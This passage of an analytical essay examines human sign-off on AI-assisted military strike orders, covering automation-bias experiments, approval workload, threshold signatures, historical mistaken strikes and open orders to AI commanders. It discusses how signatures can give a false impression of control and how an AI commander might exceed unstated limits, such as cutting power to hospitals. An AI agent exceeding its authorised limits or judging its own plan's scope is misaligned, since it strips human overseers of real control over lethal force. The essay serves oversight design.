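Kahn and colleagues describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and it is encouraging. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when their source of advice had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. That supports showing an approver the test results for the drones' recognition software.

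The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. They rejected the AI's correct answer in 44.4% of trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. Some may have rejected it because they were confident in their own first answer. Wrongly rejecting a computer's advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information.

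We can't be sure that military training explains the cadets' advantage. They had more technical education and knew more about AI, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also better at the basic task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences and still found an advantage, but they say they can't definitively prove the training was responsible.

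The cadets in the experiment also formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, which approvers often don't get to do. If software proposes a target and an area, the official sees its answer first. Asking for an independent judgment beforehand might help, though it would take longer. Kahn and colleagues also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the computer hasn't warned them of a problem. An approver who signs a faulty order because the screen showed no warning would make this kind of error.

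Better software may make such lapses more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official who has approved 500 good proposals in a row may be badly prepared to notice a wrong one.

### The dispute over review times in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. Its sources were unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli army replied that its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's rules.

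Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. If they are right, longer reviews might not have changed many decisions, because the reviewers would have applied the same standard.

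Without records of the reviews, outsiders can't tell whether approvers notice a wrong order. A signing device's log of review times would at least show whether the 20-second figure was accurate. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 80 words in 20 seconds. That might be enough time to read a short order once, but hardly enough to question it. A longer logged time wouldn't prove that anybody had thought about the target, since an official could open an order and leave the room.

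### Three signatures out of five

Threshold approval should help if different people make different mistakes. Suppose five approvers each review a bad order and any three signatures make it valid. If each approver independently misses the problem with probability *p*, the probability that the order gets through is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five approvers sign. The table applies the formula to the phishing rates from Qin and Duan and the rates from the banking experiment. The last column shows the result with only three approvers, all of whom must sign. The results are illustrations, not forecasts of what officers would do.

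| Error in the experiment | One approver misses it | Three of five sign | Three of three sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, ordinary screen | 32.7% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Phishing, explained screen | 17.7% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Account number, five or more digits changed | 21% | 7% | 0.9% |
| Account number, one digit changed | 61% | 70% | 23% |

With the explained screen, the three-of-five rule would let through about 4% of bad orders instead of 20%, so the explanations help a group of approvers more than a single one. But when most people miss an error, the rule is worse than a single approver, because five people give more chances to collect three mistaken signatures.

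Requiring all three approvers to sign protects much better against bad orders, but it also blocks good ones. Qin and Duan's users signed only about 60% of the low-risk requests on the ordinary screen. Three such people would all sign a good order about 21% of the time. The explained screen raises this to about 71%, which would still be a serious problem for a force that needed its orders by 06:00.

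Real approvers wouldn't make independent mistakes, partly because they might share an interface. Even with separate devices, some errors are harder for everyone to see. If half of all bad orders contained a subtle error that each approver missed 60% of the time, and the other half an obvious one that each missed 5.4% of the time, the average miss rate would still be 32.7%. But three of five approvers would pass about 34% of the bad orders instead of 20%, and almost all of these would contain the subtle error. Adding more officers with the same training would do little to catch subtle errors, so it might be better to have one approver check the map while another checks the target list.

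Officers may also influence each other. The third approver might see two signatures from senior colleagues and assume they have already checked the order. To prevent this, the device could hide earlier decisions until each approver has finished.

### A thousand approvals

AI can produce proposals much faster than people can check them. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces reportedly also used Maven heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, in which they attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

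An approver who took 53 seconds per order, roughly the time Qin and Duan's users took, would need 14 hours and 43 minutes to approve 1,000 orders without a break. Five approvers who each reviewed every order would need almost 74 hours in total. At 121 seconds per order, the average for the voters who noticed an error, one approver would need nearly 34 hours.

If the official had only an eight-hour shift, they would have about 29 seconds for each order, less than the 43 seconds that voters who missed the error typically spent on their ballots. Ballots and orders are different documents, so we can't infer the error rate for orders from this comparison, but a rushed official seems unlikely to do better with an order than with a ballot.

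The armed force could employ more approvers or limit how many orders the system accepts from each person in an hour. An advantage of the limit is that a commander who wanted faster approvals would have to change it openly.

### A trial with real officers

Trained officials could do better than wallet users. They understand a strike order and its consequences, they may have seen the area on a map many times, and their careers could suffer if they approve an unlawful attack. But they may also be under more pressure to sign quickly, since wallet users don't usually have a superior waiting and can put off a decision until the next day. The cadets are more like these officials than wallet users are, but they were students of about 23 who identified aircraft for a tiny amount of course credit.

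A useful trial would recruit officers who already approve operations and give them realistic orders during an exercise. The testers would randomly assign each officer to one of four screens:

- the fields and codes that the executing system receives;
- the same order in plain words, with a map;
- the plain words and map, with every difference from the commander's plan highlighted;
- the plain words and map, with an explanation that is sometimes false.

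Most of the orders in the trial should be correct, because officers who expect an error in every order will search harder than they would at work. For example, one order in 50 might contain a mistake, such as a boundary that runs through a town or the wrong date. At 53 seconds each, 50 orders would take about 44 minutes. The trial should also include longer sessions at night, since officers probably perform best in the first 44 minutes of a shift.

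If each officer saw one wrong order, the trial would need about 130 officers per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 32.7% to 17.7%. Four screens would require about 520 officers. An army could manage that, although a small one might have to run the trial over several exercises. If officers' real miss rates were much lower than those of the wallet users, the trial would need more people.

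The testers should count refusals of correct orders as well as approvals of wrong ones. Otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. They should also ask officers why they refused each order, because an officer who missed the town inside the boundary but rejected the order over a harmless abbreviation would have stopped the attack only by luck.

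## How far does an approved order settle what the forces do?

Even if the screen is accurate and the officer reads every line and correctly checks the order against the commander's plan before signing, the strike can still hit an embassy, a hospital or a school. US forces have hit all three since 1999, and in each case a trusted display could have shown the order accurately.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

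On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, explained the error to a congressional committee in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

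The CIA had the street address of the target agency's headquarters but needed coordinates, and none of its three maps showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated the position with a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate location, and mistook the embassy for the headquarters. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, but no one asked how the officer had located the building. The file sent to the military didn't warn that the location was an estimate, so military reviewers assumed it was accurate.

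Later checks relied on the same information. Reviewers compared the coordinates with a database entry, but Tenet called this circular because it couldn't expose the original error. They also looked for protected buildings near the target, but every database that listed the embassy still had it at its old address, about four miles away.

A trusted display would not have helped, because it would have shown the coordinates and the name of the supply agency exactly as they stood in the order. Tenet concluded that anyone who proposes a target in a city should say how they located it and how confident they are. Adding that information to the screen might have helped, since an approver who read "position estimated from a street address" would have had a reason to ask for a better check.

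One intelligence officer did have doubts, because he remembered that the agency's building was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. When he called again on the night of the attack, the aircraft were already on their way, and the people in Europe thought he was saying that the building was still a legitimate target. A signing system could let such an officer put a hold on an order, and the approver would have to answer the hold before the signature took effect.

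### A battery change near Kandahar, 2001

On 5 December 2001, American special forces near Kandahar, Afghanistan, asked a B-52 crew to bomb Taliban fighters across a river. The 2,000-pound bomb landed among the Americans and their Afghan allies instead. It killed three US soldiers and about 25 Afghans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, although the Pentagon at first counted six Afghan dead.

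The explanation comes from unnamed defence officials, and Central Command, which ran the war, had not confirmed it by March 2002. Loeb reported in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002) that an air controller had calculated the Taliban position's coordinates in minutes and seconds for a fighter aircraft, then again in decimal degrees, the format the bomber's crew needed. The battery in his GPS receiver then died. After a battery change, the receiver automatically displayed its own position, and the controller read those coordinates to the bomber's crew.

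A screen that showed only the digits would not have revealed the mistake, since his own coordinates looked much like the enemy's. A map showing friendly forces would probably have prevented the strike, because the target would have appeared on top of the American command post. The device could also reject any target within a kilometre of the person requesting the strike unless that person confirmed it separately. Both remedies require information about where friendly forces are, and an accurate display of the order doesn't provide it.

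### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about 29 minutes on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). Garamone (2016) reports in *Centcom Commander* that 42 people died and that the military disciplined 16 service members.

The request for the strike contained the correct coordinates, but the crew fired at another building. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, Campbell (2015), the general who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the crew had moved about eight miles away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. At that distance the aircraft's sensors were less accurate, and the coordinates led to an open field. The crew looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description they had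 received. Once the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the coordinates pointed to the intended building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

The crew also lacked the no-strike list, the military's record of places its forces must not attack. They had taken off 69 minutes early without it, and an equipment failure then stopped them from receiving electronic messages. The hospital was properly on the list, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the list but didn't notice the match.

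A trusted display for the original request would have shown the right building. The commander could have signed that order correctly, and the crew could still have fired on the hospital. A computer that compared the crew's actual aim point with the no-strike list would have been more useful. According to a CENTCOM press release (2016), the military now loads the list onto aircraft before they take off.

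A signature check might have helped in another way. The investigation found that the ground commander lacked the authority, in those circumstances, to direct the crew to attack the building. Software that accepted such orders only from people with that authority would have rejected his. But headquarters believed that the troops needed immediate protection, so a more senior officer might well have signed the order.

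### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October, so the public account depends largely on anonymous officials.

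The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says an analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system. Some staff apparently expected Maven, the software that helped them prepare targets, to detect outdated records. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike.

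A faithful screen would have shown a Revolutionary Guard facility, just as the database did. Showing the record's age as well could have warned the approver that it might be outdated. But Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as outdated, and that commanders approved strikes anyway, partly to save time. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If it is true, approvers might also have disregarded a clearer warning on their screens.

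The signing device could refuse any order based on an outdated record until an analyst had looked at the site again. Commanders would find that hard to accept at the start of a war. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, and Maven had cut some of the preparation from hours to minutes. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This check is better suited to the error at Minab than a more secure screen, because the false information was in the database before anyone wrote an order.

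### Four orders that leave different amounts open

In all four strikes, people had a particular place in mind, but an order to an AI-operated force can leave the choice of place, target or even method to software.

| Order | What the screen could show | What the executing system decides later | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on one fixed point | The point on a map, a recent photograph, the weapon and the time | The route and the moment of release | One attack on one place |
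| The drone order | The area, the hours, the target class and the limit of eight munitions | Which vehicles to attack, in what sequence, and whether to attack at all | Any attack that fits those terms |
| Standing rules of engagement | The conditions under which forces may fire | Whether a situation meets the conditions | A policy for situations that nobody has seen yet |
| Campaign objective for an AI commander | The desired result, the deadline and any limits | The targets, forces and methods, and the orders to other machines | The purpose and the limits |

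When an order targets a fixed point, the approver has settled nearly everything except whether the building is labeled correctly. The executing system should still be able to call off the strike, for example if a bus stops beside the target.

The drone order permits many different attacks. Suppose the area contains 30 vehicles that the recognition software would accept as radar vehicles, and the drones use at most one munition on each. They could attack any combination of up to eight vehicles, or none:

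C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8) = 8,656,937

C(30,8) is the number of ways to choose eight vehicles from 30. About 8.7 million sets of targets would comply with the single order the approver would have signed. Most of those sets may be equally acceptable, since a commander who wants the radars destroyed may not care which ones the drones hit first. A set that includes three weather lorries would also comply if the software had put them in the permitted class.

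*Rules of engagement* tell forces when they may use force. They can stay in effect for months and apply to events that nobody foresaw. American rules let forces respond to hostile intent, which roughly means a threat of imminent attack. A screen could display the full definition. But if the approver signed it on 1 December and a fast boat approached an armed drone vessel on 20 January, the software, rather than the approver, would have to determine whether the boat was attacking, smuggling or fishing.

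Some rules leave software less to interpret. "Fire at any missile on course to hit this ship" depends mainly on measurements of speed and direction, and ships already have automatic guns that do this. An approver who signs such a rule has a fair idea of what it permits. "Respond to hostile intent" leaves a machine much more to interpret.

A campaign objective leaves the most undecided. An official might sign the sentence "Stop enemy air defences from threatening our aircraft in the northern sector by 1 January." An AI commander could attack the radars, jam them, or cut off the region's electricity, which would also black out its hospitals. The screen would show the sentence accurately whichever method the AI later chose. Signed limits on area and munitions would restrict the damage, but they couldn't ensure that the campaign was sensible.

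The signatures could even give a misleading impression of control. The AI commander would need its own key to sign orders to the drones, and a certificate from the official authorising it to do so. An investigator could trace every strike order back to the official through valid signatures, even if no person had read any of those orders.

The armed force could avoid this by requiring a person to sign each strike order the AI wrote. But an approver who signed 200 a day would see only individual attacks, with no clear view of the plan behind them. The force could instead require a human signature only before the AI does something new, such as attacking a different class of target. People would have to define "new" in advance, and the AI commander shouldn't decide whether its own plan met the definition.

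### Whether mission command is a fair comparison

Human subordinates receive open orders too. In *mission command*, which has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, the commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and leaves much of the method to the people carrying it out. For example, a captain might be ordered to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross at dawn. If the bridge collapses, a good captain looks for a ford instead of continuing to guard the site, because the purpose was to get the convoy across.

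Defenders of AI commanders can reasonably ask why a machine's orders should settle more than a captain's. Human discretion also worked badly in some of the cases above. At Kunduz the crew had the right coordinates but chose to trust a description instead. Software with a copy of the no-strike list could have checked the aim point against it in a fraction of a second, however long the battle had lasted.

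Armies don't give every subordinate the same discretion. Under US Army doctrine, it depends on factors including the subordinate's competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. How an AI compares with a captain differs from one factor to the next.

Competence is the easiest quality to test. Engineers can run software through 10,000 simulated missions, far more than any captain could attempt. The results may not carry over to a real battlefield, but the same is true of a captain's exercises.

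A colonel who has worked with a captain for a year has seen how the captain behaves when a plan fails, and can allow more freedom as trust grows. An overnight software update can change how an AI commander behaves, so the old version's record may be a poor guide to the new one. Twelve drones with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake when an order is confusing, whereas twelve captains would probably interpret it in several ways, and one of them might ask what it means.

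Shared understanding is even harder to establish. Commanders often ask subordinates to explain an order back before acting on it, which exposes many misunderstandings. An AI commander could also give a fluent explanation, but it would be weaker evidence of what will happen. A captain who explains a plan will also carry it out, while in an AI system one program may write the explanation and others may choose the targets and fly the drones.

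The comparison also assumes that subordinates respect limits, including obvious ones that nobody stated. A captain with orders to open a road should know not to shell a village to save an hour. An army couldn't assume that an AI commander would recognise the same limit, and nobody can write down every such limit in advance.

This matters most when the order is a campaign objective, because the AI commander carrying it out would probably be a general-purpose agent, able to plan many steps and use many tools. A drone's recognition software has far fewer ways to exceed its orders.

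The analogy with mission command therefore works better for the drone order than for an AI commander, because the drone's task is narrow and testers can measure its software's mistakes. An army could test the analogy by giving captains and an AI system the same open orders in a series of exercises. The commander would review every decision the orders left open, without knowing who made it, and mark the ones they would have forbidden. If the commander rejected 2% of the captains' decisions and 15% of the AI's, the AI should not get as much freedom as the captains.

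### Simulated previews

A preview could give the approver some idea of what an open order is likely to cause. A computer would run the drone order many times on a model of the area, with the vehicles in slightly different places and the recognition software making its usual mistakes. The approver might then read this summary, with invented figures, beside the map:

- In 1,000 simulated runs, the drones usually destroyed between four and seven radar vehicles.
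- In 61 runs, they hit at least one vehicle that was not a radar.
- In 9 runs, a munition landed within 100 metres of an occupied house.

The preview shows the approver information that the order doesn't contain. An approver can't tell from "Radar vehicles only" and "at most 8" that roughly one attack in 16 would hit the wrong vehicle. The preview should also show the worst runs in detail, because an average can hide a run in which three munitions land beside a school.

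Previews would also show how much an order leaves open. An order to attack a fixed point would produce almost the same attack in every run, while the drone order might produce hundreds of different sets of targets. If an AI commander attacked radars in some runs and power stations in others, the approver would know that the objective needed to be more specific before anyone signed it.

Even a perfect simulation would leave some uncertainty. If none of the 1,000 runs harms a civilian, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three attacks in every thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level. (At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 runs is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.)

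Errors in the simulation's data are a bigger worry. The planners of the Belgrade strike assessed possible damage to nearby sites, which was a simple kind of preview. They found no sensitive buildings in the area because the databases had the embassy in the wrong place. A simulation of the Minab strike that relied on the main targeting database would have shown missiles hitting a military facility. A simulation of the Kunduz strike would have shown the crew firing on the right building, unless its designers had included sensor errors of several hundred metres. Of the four strikes, only the one near Kandahar looks like a mistake that a preview would probably have caught, provided its map included the American position.

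A preview is a forecast, and the approver can't turn it into an instruction by signing it. If M is the order, the two can be written as:

preview = Sim(M, assumed situation, model of the drones)

outcome = what the real drones do with M in the real situation

The executing system receives only M. Rerunning the simulation at 05:30 with newer intelligence would change the preview but not M or its signature. If the signature also covered a hash of the preview, investigators would know which forecast the approver had seen. But a finding that nine simulated runs in 1,000 ended near an occupied house is not an instruction the drones can carry out. If the approver was willing to sign only because no simulated munition fell on the town, the staff should exclude the town from the permitted area, which a mechanism can enforce.

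The forecast also needs protection. A hand-sized signing device couldn't run the simulation, so the result would come from a larger computer that an intruder might control. The intruder could make a dangerous attack look safe by changing only the forecast. The device should verify a signature from the team that runs the simulation, and label the result as a forecast so that the approver doesn't mistake it for part of the order.

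Armed forces could check the forecasts against the results of real attacks. If 200 attacks each have a predicted 5% chance of hitting a wrong vehicle, about ten should hit one. If 30 did, approvers should stop relying on the preview until the engineers had corrected it. Someone would have to investigate what each munition hit, even when nobody had complained about the attack.

A forecast for a mobile target also goes out of date quickly. If the approver signs at 05:35, the computer could repeat the simulation at 05:55 with the latest positions. Suppose the chance of a munition landing near an occupied house has risen from 1% to 6% because a convoy of families has stopped beside the road. The system could withhold the order until the approver has seen the new forecast and signed again. After take-off, the approver would have to ask the recall authority to bring the drones back, and jamming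 might keep the message from reaching the drones.
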